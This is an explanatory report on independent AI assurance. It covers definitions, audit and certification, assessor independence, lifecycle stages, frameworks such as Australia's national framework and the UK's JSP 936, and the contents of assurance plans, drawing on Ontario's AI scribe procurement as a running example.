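# Independent assurance of AI systems: frameworks, plans and reviews at each lifecycle stage

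## What is AI assurance, and when is it independent?

AI assurance is the work of producing and testing grounds for confidence that an AI system meets its aims without unacceptable risk. Most of those who need it, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software or a commander deciding whether to trust a targeting aid, did not build the system. The term came from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before it reached AI, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). AI assurance is now also a trade, with more than 524 companies working in the British market, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

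An example from Canada shows what AI assurance is for. An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, has approved 20 vendors from whom doctors and other health professionals can buy one. A family doctor who picks a scribe from that list would want to know how often it writes down the wrong drug, whether it works with her patients' accents, and where the recordings go. She would also want to know whether anyone has tested the version on her computer, and whether the tester had something to sell.

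The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes problems with the approved systems and their selection that she could learn little about from the list. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. All 20 approved systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The vendors still won approval because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. On security and privacy, the agency relied mainly on the vendors' own declarations, and 11 of the 20 submitted no third-party audit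 report.

Press coverage focused on the fabrications, but doctors who use scribes, writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, thought the bigger news was the agency's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and that such tools change fast. The old errors may since have been fixed, but the current versions may be better or worse in ways the old tests cannot reveal.

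Within its limits, the testing worked, in that the medical evaluators found and recorded the errors. But Ontario lacked a sound connection between their findings and the agency's decisions. Supplying that connection is a large part of what assurance adds to testing.

### Three definitions

The UK government describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a "process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life cycle, so that the system operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders. The paper comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for US government agencies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds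 for sufficient confidence" that a system operating within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

These definitions give different results when applied to the same case. Suppose a scribe vendor finds and fixes its drug-name errors but tells nobody. Under MITRE's definition, this is assurance, because the vendor has found and managed a risk. Under the British definition, the job is unfinished, because the vendor has communicated nothing to the doctors who must decide whether to trust the product. Under the Defense Department definition, finding and fixing the errors is part of the "AI assurance process", and assurance is the grounds that process produces. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in it and have accepted the case for it. A developer can therefore complete every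 step of the process and still not have an assured system.

Both American definitions cover effectiveness as well as harm. If doctors have to rewrite every note an AI scribe produces, the scribe fails under both definitions, even though the rewriting keeps it from endangering anyone. Robbins and colleagues consider this wider scope a distinguishing feature of AI assurance, which includes low-severity problems that only make the system less useful.

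The main disagreement is over who sets the criteria. The UK government ties assurance to published technical standards, arguing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Kapusta and colleagues prescribe no level of performance or risk, and ask the developers of each system to establish the criteria by which stakeholders will judge it. Common standards let a buyer compare products, but the UK government concedes in its later roadmap that standards for AI systems, and for those who assure them, are still developing. Tailored criteria can fit a particular mission closely, but there is a risk that a developer helps set the test for its own system. Ontario's experience shows that neither approach is safe by itself. Supply Ontario applied the same criteria to everyone, but those criteria gave too little weight to whether the notes were accurate.

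### Testing, evaluation, audit and certification

All four of these activities contribute to assurance, and people often mistake one of them for the whole. The most exact vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, the long-established practice of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for its terms, defines testing as using a procedure to determine one or more of a thing's characteristics. Running two recordings through a scribe and counting the mistakes is a test. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a test can be the basis for a statement that a product conforms, but does not include that statement.

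Evaluation means judging what risks and effects test results imply, for instance by comparing them with a benchmark. AI researchers also use the word for the test itself. In MITRE's process, the assurance team works out what the stakeholders need and ranks the risks before testing and evaluation. The team can't test for a problem with accents, for example, until someone has thought of it.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an audit is a process of gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far something meets requirements set beforehand. Certification is a third party's statement that it has been shown to meet them. When a supplier makes that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial.

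A certificate is only as useful as the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not help that buyer. The same limit applies to the documents that 11 scribe vendors failed to submit, which included certificates under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A vendor could hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate while its scribe still recorded the wrong drug.

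### Audit against assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audit from assurance more sharply than the standards bodies do. It draws on business accounting, where it says an audit checks a firm's statements against its activities, while assurance also examines how the firm produces those statements. The paper carries three differences over to AI. First, audits look at a system's outcomes, while assurance also covers the process that led to them. Second, assurance runs through the whole lifecycle, whereas auditors come mainly after deployment. Third, audits are more punitive, in that they establish what is wrong and which rules the system breaks, while people doing assurance work with the system's stakeholders to fix the problems. An audit can still be a large component of assurance.

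Plenty of serious work called "audit" counts as assurance under this distinction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Raji and colleagues, who frame audits as end-to-end evaluations throughout the lifecycle, and Birhane and colleagues, whose "ecosystem audits" include the processes of design and deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the most capable AI systems examine a developer's governance and safety decisions as well as its models, and combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring. The Ontario report, a performance audit, also examined a process and made ten recommendations for improvement, nearly all of which the public bodies concerned accepted in full.

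So the distinction is more useful for stating what good practice should include than for interpreting a document's title. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose "assurance" to emphasize a proactive and potentially voluntary approach. Someone who receives an "AI audit" still has to read it to find out whether the auditor saw only the system's outputs, and when.

### First, second and third party

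The same caution applies to the word "independent". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts those who assess a product into first parties (generally its supplier or manufacturer), second parties (generally its purchaser or user) and third parties (independent entities). ISO/IEC define the categories more strictly, requiring a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no user interest in the product. The category depends more on who controls the assessment than on who employs the assessor. If a company hires an outside consultant to carry out an internal audit under its direction, the work is still first-party.

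The scribe vendors' signed declarations were first-party assurance. Supply Ontario acted as a second party, since central procurement bodies represent the interests of users. A security firm that audits a vendor's controls without taking direction from the vendor is a third party. An organisation's label depends on its relationship to what is being assessed. Supply Ontario is the second party to a scribe but the first party to its own procurement process, which the Auditor General of Ontario examined from outside.

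Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, to mean anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They tried out their method on two systems, one of which was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. If the agency's internal audit unit repeated the exercise, its report would count as third-party assurance on the loose definition, because the unit had no part in building the tool. On the strict definition it would be first-party, because the agency would be examining its own system. A family ranked low on the list would expect "third-party assurance" to come from a reviewer with no stake in the agency's reputation, but the reviewer may report to the same director who wants the tool in use. Kim and colleagues focus on third parties to reduce conflicts of interest, yet their definition allows this one. In this report, "third party" therefore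 means an outside organisation.

An assessor can also be independent without being a third party. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. A large customer can be independent of its supplier in this sense and still be a second party, with its own interest in the result. Independence does not guarantee effort either. Supply Ontario accepted the vendors' claims about where they stored patients' data without checking them, though nothing suggests that the vendors controlled the agency. Assurance is independent when the people who judge the evidence are free of control by those whose system is being assessed. They may still lack the access, skill or incentive to examine the system thoroughly.

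### The lifecycle

Assurance covers more than the finished product, so it needs a defined set of lifecycle stages. The seven stages below closely follow the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which combines planning and design in one phase and treats data as a separate phase.

| Stage | What happens | A question to ask about an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An organisation decides what problem to solve and whether AI suits it | Would a scribe save doctors enough time to justify the risk? |
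| Design and data | The team sets requirements and collects data | Do the recordings include the accents that doctors will hear? |
| Development | The team builds a model or adapts an existing one | Which model does the scribe run on, and who can change it? |
| Testing | Testers compare the system with its requirements | How often does the note name the wrong drug? |
| Deployment | The system enters real use | Do doctors know that they must check each note? |
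| Operation | People use the system and someone monitors it | Has the error rate moved since the last update? |
| Retirement | The organisation takes the system out of service | What becomes of the stored recordings? |

Other lists divide the lifecycle differently. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three stages: discover, operate and retire. Kim and colleagues begin with "value proposition", the question of whether AI brings a net benefit. Their list ends at monitoring, although a private firm had already decommissioned one of the two systems they studied. The OECD adds that the phases often repeat and need not happen in order. For example, a scribe vendor that discovers a problem with accents during operation goes back to collecting data.

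Kim and colleagues argue for assessing a system at several stages, partly because faults are typically cheaper to fix early. Buyers seldom have the chance to do this. Supply Ontario first saw the AI scribes when they were ready for testing, and it relied on the vendors' records for everything before that.

### From claim to decision

An assurance claim is a testable statement that the system's stakeholders need to be confident in. Kapusta and colleagues start with one broad claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its scope without unacceptable risk. They then have developers break it into smaller claims that somebody can check. For the scribe, one of these might be that, in consultations in English at a family practice, fewer than one note in a hundred names the wrong drug.

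Evidence for the claim would come from consultations in which the testers know the right answer. Ontario used two recordings, which are too few to support the claim even if the scribe gets both right. A scribe that named the wrong drug in 78% of notes would still get two in a row right about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level, two correct notes rule out only error rates above roughly 78%. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more, the testers would need 299 correct notes in a row, the smallest number for which a scribe with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors (0.99²⁹⁹ < 0.05).

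Even 299 clean notes don't establish the claim without an argument connecting them to it. The calculation assumes that the test consultations are a fair sample of those the doctor will hold, and that she will use the same version of the scribe as the testers. If all the recordings feature actors with Toronto accents in a quiet room, the claim is still unproven even though the number is correct. The claim, the evidence and a structured argument linking them make up an assurance case.

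A developer might defend a weaker scribe by claiming that doctors will catch the remaining errors before they sign the notes, but that claim needs its own evidence. In Ontario, the medical technology body OntarioMD had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but nobody required them to confirm in the software that they had done so.

In the last step, someone with the authority to decide must judge whether the assurance case is good enough and the remaining risk tolerable, because no AI system is free of risk. Kapusta and colleagues split this step into two, a review of the assurance case and then its acceptance, under rules the developer has written in advance. Supply Ontario used a points total for both. A bidder that passed the first round on its own attestations needed 371 out of 530 points, and could have reached that total while scoring zero for accuracy, system security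 and bias controls.

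## What is an AI assurance framework, and what does endorsing one mean?

An AI assurance framework is a standing set of rules that a government, ministry or company applies to all the AI systems in its charge. It sets out which systems need assurance, what their developers or buyers must show, who reviews the evidence and who decides. The scoring rules that allowed an AI scribe to win approval with zero for accuracy applied to a single round of buying. A similar mistake in a framework would do more damage because it would affect every system assessed under it.

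A complete framework has seven parts. Suppose Ontario wrote one for AI in clinics. Its scope would determine whether a scribe counts as AI or as dictation software. Its principles would name what the province wants to protect, such as patients' safety and privacy. Its risk tiers would put a scribe in a higher tier than a tool that books appointments. The required evidence might include a minimum number of test consultations. Roles would make particular people responsible for running the tests and keeping the records. Decision rights would give someone the power to approve or withdraw a scribe, and reporting rules would ensure that people outside the project hear about the scribe's errors.

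Real frameworks leave some of this open, and whoever applies them has to fill the gaps. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which the federal, state and territory governments wrote together, leaves a great deal open, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive better known as JSP 936 Part 1, leaves less.

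| Part | Australia's national framework | JSP 936 Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that governments develop, buy or use | AI for a defence need, but not search engines or low-risk office tools |
| Principles | Eight AI ethics principles | Five AI ethical principles |
| Risk tiers | None; agencies judge case by case | Five ratings, from minor to critical |
| Required evidence | Suggested methods, no thresholds | Evidence in proportion to risk; each project sets its own targets |
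| Roles | Each government assigns them | A responsible AI senior officer in each major organisation |
| Decision rights | Each government assigns them | The risk rating determines who approves |
| Reporting | A recommended register of AI uses | Annual statements to a top official |

### Australia's national framework

Australia's federal, state and territory governments each buy and run their own AI. In June 2023 their data and digital ministers agreed to work towards a common approach, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), the federal government's digital adviser. A working group led by the Commonwealth and New South Wales started from the state's 2022 framework. The Data and Digital Ministers Meeting agreed to an initial version of the common framework in February 2024 and took up the final version in Darwin on 21 June.

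The framework has five cornerstones: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Many departments already have them in some form. Under governance, the policy or business area that wants the AI should lead its introduction, with technologists in support. Data governance covers the quality and handling of the data behind a system. The risk-based approach means judging each use separately, reviewing the risks when a system moves from one lifecycle stage to the next, and considering a review body or committee for high-risk uses. Governments should follow relevant standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, "where practical". The framework's most concrete advice is on procurement. It suggests that buyers consider proof of performance testing throughout a system's life, and whether the vendor could support an investigation if something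 goes wrong. This advice could have helped Supply Ontario, which relied on vendors' declarations.

Below the cornerstones, the framework lists 27 practices, grouped under Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. Under these principles, AI should do good for people and the environment, respect human rights, treat people fairly, protect their privacy and data, and work reliably and safely. People should also be able to find out when AI significantly affects them and to challenge the result, and someone should be accountable for it. The reliability and safety principle has the most practices, with five. Under those five, a public hospital that wanted an AI scribe should use suitable data, run a small pilot, test and verify the system's performance, monitor it in use, and be ready to switch it off. For testing, the governments suggest methods such as performance metrics and red teaming, in which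 testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They set no minimum number of test consultations and no tolerable error rate, so a hospital could truthfully report that it had tested a scribe after playing it Ontario's two recordings.

In four of the 27 practices, the Australian Government and its partners write that governments "will" comply with human rights protections, anti-discrimination law, privacy law and the law on administrative decisions, which they already had to do. Almost everywhere else the word is "should", even where the practice is to keep records as legislation requires. One of the few firmer duties comes under accountability, where governments "must ensure incorrect outputs are flagged and addressed". The governments add that some uses won't need every practice applied in detail.

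Each government sets any more specific requirements according to its own laws and circumstances. This is sensible because a small territory may not be able to staff the review committees that New South Wales can, and a rule written for one state's privacy law may not fit another's. However, hospitals on either side of a state border could put the same AI scribe through quite different tests and both describe their approach as aligned with the national framework.

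### What the ministers endorsed

The communiqué of the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2024) has three sentences on AI. In them, the ministers "endorsed" the framework, predicted that it would align governments' use of AI, and committed to "flexibility, responsiveness and continued collaboration" on AI assurance. They made no other commitment on AI and set no deadline, penalty or duty to report progress. South Australia and Tasmania sent officials in place of their ministers. New Zealand's officials also attended, but the country is not a party to the communiqué.

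Other accounts of the same act use stronger or weaker words. In *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, two federal ministers and one from New South Wales (Gallagher, Husic and Dib, 2024) announced that governments had "agreed to and released" the framework and "will align" their assurance to it. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, the framework "recommends" practices. The New South Wales information and privacy regulator, IPC NSW, "encourages" state agencies to consider how the framework supports their existing duties, in *National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in government*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records an adoption in *Adopted the National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. In *Federal Govt establishes national framework for assurance of AI*, the trade publication FST Media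 reported that governments "will be required to consider" eight cornerstones. This turns a recommendation into a requirement and mistakes the framework's eight principles for its cornerstones, of which there are five.

The communiqué and the framework support a reading close to the press release from Gallagher and colleagues. The governments made a political commitment to bring their separate rules into line with a shared text. A minister who ignored it might have to explain that to colleagues or voters, but neither document gives citizens a new right they can enforce. The legal obligations come from existing laws, and each government's own orders bind its public service. New South Wales had required its agencies to use an assurance framework since 2022, two years before the national endorsement.

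### What followed

The Digital Transformation Agency committed to developing and piloting a framework for federal agencies, which later informed federal AI policy. Ministers also continued to discuss AI, but with a different emphasis. The communiqué of the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2025) discusses AI innovation under the heading of productivity and efficiency, which the ministers made a priority for 2026. In February 2026 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2026) made emerging technologies, including AI, a standing item. The Australian Department of Finance's *Data and Digital Ministers Meeting advances national priorities* describes the meeting as a forum where ministers "set shared direction", which fits the view that its endorsements guide governments without binding them.

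New South Wales's new Office for AI announced a redesigned AI Assessment Framework in February 2026, according to GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026). The old framework relied on long self-assessments by the project team. The new one automatically identifies how much oversight a system needs, and the office says an assessment takes under 30 minutes, down from days. Low-risk systems pass through quickly, but a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services would rate as high risk, because it might collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. That rating triggers a privacy impact assessment, cybersecurity and legal reviews, accessibility requirements and a referral to the state's AI Review Committee.

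The national framework cites the New South Wales self-assessment as a way to identify and manage risks. Less than two years after the framework's endorsement, the state replaced the self-assessment with something that GovTech Review describes as faster and less subjective, so the framework's example is now out of date.

The half hour is also only the time needed to sort a system into a tier. If a chatbot turns out to need a privacy assessment, carrying out that assessment takes longer. The sorting also depends on the information the agency provides. If the agency fails to foresee that people will type their medical history into the chatbot, the system may end up in too low a tier. The state tested the redesign across several agencies, but GovTech Review reports no figures on how often it chose the right tier. Still, the endorsement seems to have had some effect, because the Office for AI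 aligned the new framework with the national one as well as with the European Union's AI Act, although the tiers, the mandatory safeguards and the committee are New South Wales's own.

### JSP 936 and the level of approval

A Joint Service Publication, or JSP, is one of the UK Ministry of Defence's internal rulebooks. JSP 936 applies to all ministry staff, from early research to the disposal of equipment. It covers systems ranging from software that recognises objects in surveillance footage to language models used in human resources. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. The ministry's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

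Every project team must assess the project's ethical risks at the start, and again if its scope or outputs change enough to alter the risk. The team rates the risk by considering impact and likelihood together, and the rating determines which level of the ministry must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
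| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A project can therefore go to ministers even if its cost is far below the usual financial threshold.

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. Suppose a system picks out military vehicles in drone footage. Without controls, the team rates the risk of a strike on civilians as severe. It then adds a rule that a trained analyst must confirm every identification, and the rating falls to moderate, which moves approval down from the Second Permanent Under Secretary to the Army. But the ministry defines residual risk as the risk when controls are "in place and working as intended", so the team rates the system as if the analyst will catch the errors.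 An analyst who sees hundreds of correct identifications in a shift may stop checking closely. Ontario's reliance on doctors to correct their scribes' notes had the same weakness.

A rating based on the risk before controls would send many systems to the top of the ministry however well their teams had managed the dangers, and teams would gain nothing at the approval stage by adding a good control. The ministry also has some protection against optimistic ratings. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions on risk. AI with "kinetic effects" (broadly, weapons) and AI in novel or contentious uses merit special attention, and teams must refer such projects to the ministry's central AI policy unit where the ethical risk warrants top-level ownership. The sentence that sets this duty is ambiguous, however, and it is unclear whether teams must refer a weapon with a moderate rating.

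JSP 936 sets a stricter duty to halt than Australia's advice that governments "should be prepared" to disengage a system. The ministry requires deployment or development to halt safely if significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage the risks sufficiently. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. JSP 936 does not name the person who gives the order, which matters when troops are relying on a system, because switching it off may be risky too.

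The ministry uses the term "assurance risk" for the risk that the assurance process itself falls short, for instance because nobody can trace a requirement through a machine-learning model to the behaviour that is supposed to meet it. In some applications this risk will be too great, and the ministry forbids the use of AI in them.

Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who ensures that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. When a system passes from one organisation to another, for example from developers to an operational command, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". If a board states that "all our high-risk projects have had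 an ethical risk assessment", for example, an auditor should be able to find those assessments. The annual statement is mainly about how an organisation governs its AI, so it isn't evidence that a particular drone system works.

### The directive in practice

In the cover note to JSP 936, the ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that could not yet meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry also declined to publish a list of compliant systems, saying that compliance depends more on how a system does its job than on what the job is.

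Eleven months later, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the UK Ministry of Defence's implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had nominated senior officers. Over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority had not yet used AI. The greatest difficulty in all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and some lacked the maturity to act as "intelligent customers" who can tell a good AI product from a bad one.

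The ministry concludes from the statements that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is first-party evidence because the organisations were describing themselves. The ministry didn't publish how many systems were in each risk tier, how many projects were referred upwards or how many systems were halted, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. The list of what the senior officers don't do is more informative. They don't develop, test or certify AI systems, and they aren't responsible for assuring individual systems. That work falls to project teams and technical experts, who are in short supply.

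Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). Through a structured interpretation of the requirements in JSP 936 Part 1, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, interaction between humans and AI, and ethical considerations. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they conclude that the directive is a foundation for governance but that implementing it needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. Their method can show where a project team would struggle to judge what is enough to meet a requirement, but not how often real teams have gone wrong.

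JSP 936 requires a project to define its performance targets and demonstrate that it meets them, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, but it does not set the targets. For the drone system, one team might demand 99% accuracy in clear weather and another 95% across all weather, and each could argue that it had complied. The ministry also requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this has yet to become concrete in contracts. A supplier whose contract specifies no monitoring rate has little reason to pay for frequent checks.

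The ministry has since filled some of the gaps. Part 2 of JSP 936 has a five-question primer, which *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide to military AI ethics, recommends using for triage, with the answers recorded in an evidence log that grows with the project. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a practitioners' handbook organised around the system lifecycle. The law firm Burges Salmon regards it as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure their AI in practice. Such guidance helps explain what to do, but there is still a shortage of people with the skills to do it.

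### Four acts that people call endorsement

"Endorsed" can mean that someone has adopted a framework, approved a plan, accepted an assurance case or recognised a certifier. Different people perform these acts and are responsible for different things. The Australian ministers used the word in only one of these senses.

Ministers, boards or the heads of an organisation adopt a framework. They become answerable for the quality of the rules, and for giving staff the time, money and skills to follow them. The Ministry of Defence's shortage of experts is a failing at this level, because a project manager can't fix it alone. Adoption does not show that anyone has applied the rules to a particular system, or that the rules are specific enough to catch a bad system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI-produced information in public services, examined 37 British and EU documents with assurance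 requirements. The documents call for testing and oversight, but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. As the study points out, the existence of such requirements "does not establish that outputs are dependable".

**Approving a plan.** In the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, each system needs an assurance plan that defines how people will maintain assurance over the system's lifecycle. The approver, who might be a customer, a programme manager or an oversight board, is answerable for judging whether the plan, if carried out, will produce enough evidence for a decision about the system. For an AI scribe, the approver should notice if the plan includes only two test recordings, or only speakers with one accent. Approval does not mean that anyone has run the tests or that the scribe has passed them. Carrying out a good plan may well show that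 the system is unfit for use.

**Accepting an assurance case** comes closest to judging that a system is safe. The person who accepts the case, whom the Ministry of Defence would call a risk owner, is accountable for the decision to go ahead. Acceptance covers only the version, users and conditions in the case, so an AI scribe that is acceptable in a quiet family practice may not be in an emergency department.

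Another competent person might have refused the same case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with stakeholders about using assurance cases to certify autonomous machinery and AI safety functions. One problem they raised was finding objective criteria for accepting a case, since different auditors should ideally reach the same result. The reasoning that links evidence to claim is also easy to neglect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them "create the appearance of assurance". For example, a large set of test reports can impress a risk owner even if all the tests took place in conditions that the system will never meet again.

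**Recognising a certifier** means endorsing an organisation that assesses others. An accreditation body, or a government that keeps a list of approved assessors, becomes answerable for its judgement that the certifier is competent and impartial. It does not vouch for each certificate, let alone a certified supplier's AI system. In defence, such recognition is still at an early stage. When the ministry issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that several factors limit both the supply of and demand for AI assurance services.

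The drone system could pass through all four kinds of endorsement. Suppose it then mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. The ministry would have to explain why its rules allowed approval at that level. The person who approved the plan would have to say whether it included tests on ambulances, and the risk owner would have to explain why the chance of such an error seemed tolerable. If the supplier held a certificate, the accreditation body would answer only for having judged the certifier competent. If an investigator asked all four whether they had "endorsed the system", each could say yes, and the investigator still might not know who had examined its errors.

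### From "endorsed" to "safe"

An endorsement of a framework is direct evidence only about the quality of its rules, and it is weak evidence even of that. A minister or salesperson may argue that a system is safe because it falls under an endorsed framework, but for that to follow, the rules must cover the system and be good enough to make it safe when followed. The team must also have followed them, someone must have judged the results acceptable, and the system in use must still resemble the one tested.

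The argument can fail even when people obey the rules. In Ontario, following Supply Ontario's scoring rules more faithfully would not have kept out an AI scribe that recorded the wrong drug. Australia's framework has a different weakness. It sets no pass mark, so an agency can follow it in good faith and still choose a threshold that is too low, and nobody could tell this from the ministers' endorsement.

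JSP 936 excludes common office tools where the risk from their output is low, so its coverage depends on how a tool is used. Using such a tool to tidy up a newsletter is plainly out of scope. If the same officer uses it to summarise intelligence reports before a decision, the risk is no longer low and the exclusion should no longer apply, but someone has to notice the change. The ministry leaves it to users to use out-of-scope tools responsibly, including checking their output.

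Checking whether a team followed the rules means looking at its people and records. JSP 936 permits tailoring where an AI application can't meet some requirements, if the team assesses and manages the additional risk. So two systems "under JSP 936" may have met different sets of requirements. Because experts are scarce, a busy team may also complete the required documents without anyone who could find flaws in them.

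Even a well-founded acceptance can become outdated. CSIS points out that machine-learning models drift as their data, their adversaries or the conditions around them change, so a system that tested well "can fail six months into operational use". For example, the drone system may encounter a new kind of camouflage that was in none of its test images, while the framework is still in force and the minister's signature still valid.

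Outsiders can use an endorsed framework to work out which documents should exist. A system under JSP 936 should have an ethical risk rating, an approver at the level matching that rating, and evidence for the decision. A system in an Australian agency should have an entry in a register of AI uses, if the agency follows the recommended practice. A journalist, auditor or member of parliament can ask to see these documents, and ask which version of the system the tests covered and who accepted the remaining risk. In defence, security may justify withholding some of the answers, but if the agency itself can't find them, the endorsement gives no reason to trust the system.

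## What goes into an AI assurance management plan?

An AI assurance management plan sets out how the people responsible for one system will build grounds for confidence in it, who will judge the result, and how they will keep the system assured once it is in use. Frameworks such as JSP 936 leave specific figures to the plan, so the plan for a drone project, for example, has to state how often the system may mistake an ambulance for a truck.

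The plan's name varies more than its contents. Robbins and colleagues write of an "AI Assurance Plan", Kapusta and colleagues of an "assurance plan", and the UK Ministry of Defence of "planning documents". The *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) from InfoGovANZ, an information governance network in Australia and New Zealand, has a narrower title but covers much of the same material. In all of them, a team describes the system, states what it must achieve, and assigns people to check whether it does. InfoGovANZ also has teams record what the plan does not cover, and why. For example, if the plan states that an AI scribe was tested only on adult consultations, a children's doctor who reads it knows not to rely on the results.

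### MITRE's thirteen components

The plan that Robbins and colleagues describe records the system and lists what people must do. They based it partly on the safety plans that engineers write for machinery. Of its thirteen components, four cover managing the assurance work, three characterise the system, and six cover keeping it assured. The team fills them in over four steps: discovering what needs assurance, characterising and prioritising the risks, evaluating them, and managing them. The weak entries below are invented examples for an AI scribe like those in Ontario.

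| Component | What the team writes down | A weak entry | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored process | The assurance activities this system needs | "Follow the standard process" | Discover |
| Resources and timelines | Staff, money and dates for each activity, its review and its approval | "Testing in spring", with no time for review | Discover |
| Responsible parties | Who does each activity and who approves the outcome | "The project team", for both | Discover |
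| Governance policies | The organisation's AI policies and what they mean for this system | A link to the privacy policy | Discover |
| System description | The problem, the proposed system, its uses and effects | "Saves doctors time" | Discover |
| Requirements | What the system must do, in testable form, with reasons | "Notes must be accurate" | Discover |
| Risk assessment | Each hazard, its harm and its likelihood | "AI may make mistakes: medium" | Characterise and evaluate; update in manage |
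| Records and communication | What to record, where to keep it, whom to tell | "Keep minutes" | Manage |
| Configuration management | The versions and settings that make up the accepted system | "Latest version" | Manage |
| Change management | How to make a change, and which changes reopen the assurance process | "Retest after major changes", with no definition of "major" | Manage |
| Issue management | How to report and resolve problems, who does it and by when | An email address that nobody has to read | Manage |
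| Monitoring | What to watch, how, and who watches | "Monitor performance" | Manage |
| Verification and validation | The tests for each requirement and risk | "Try some sample recordings" | Manage |

Most of the weak entries are worded so that nobody could show the team had broken them. "Notes must be accurate", for example, can't fail a test unless it has a threshold, such as "fewer than one note in a hundred names the wrong drug". In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that every requirement should come with an explanation of how the team will demonstrate it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance. Robbins and colleagues extend this to risks. A tester can check an estimate that the scribe will put the wrong drug in one note in 500, but not a rating of "medium".

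Finding the risks is harder. A scribe might run on a general-purpose language model whose general weaknesses are well known, but nobody has checked how it handles a consultation in which a daughter interprets for her father. MITRE has since published a longer list to help with this step, *The AI Assurance Landscape*, which combines more than 50 existing frameworks into 66 assurance needs in 11 categories. Such a list helps a team avoid forgetting something obvious, but a team that has never sat in on a consultation could work through all 66 needs and still miss the risks that arise when a relative interprets.

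The entry on responsible parties is likely to go out of date first. Robbins and colleagues expect the person ultimately accountable for assurance to change over the system's lifecycle. When a government office buys a system, that office is best placed to create the plan, the vendor helps to find and reduce the risks, and separate testers assess the results. After deployment, other people monitor the system. If the plan names only the procurement manager, it will have no owner when she moves on to another purchase after the contract is signed.

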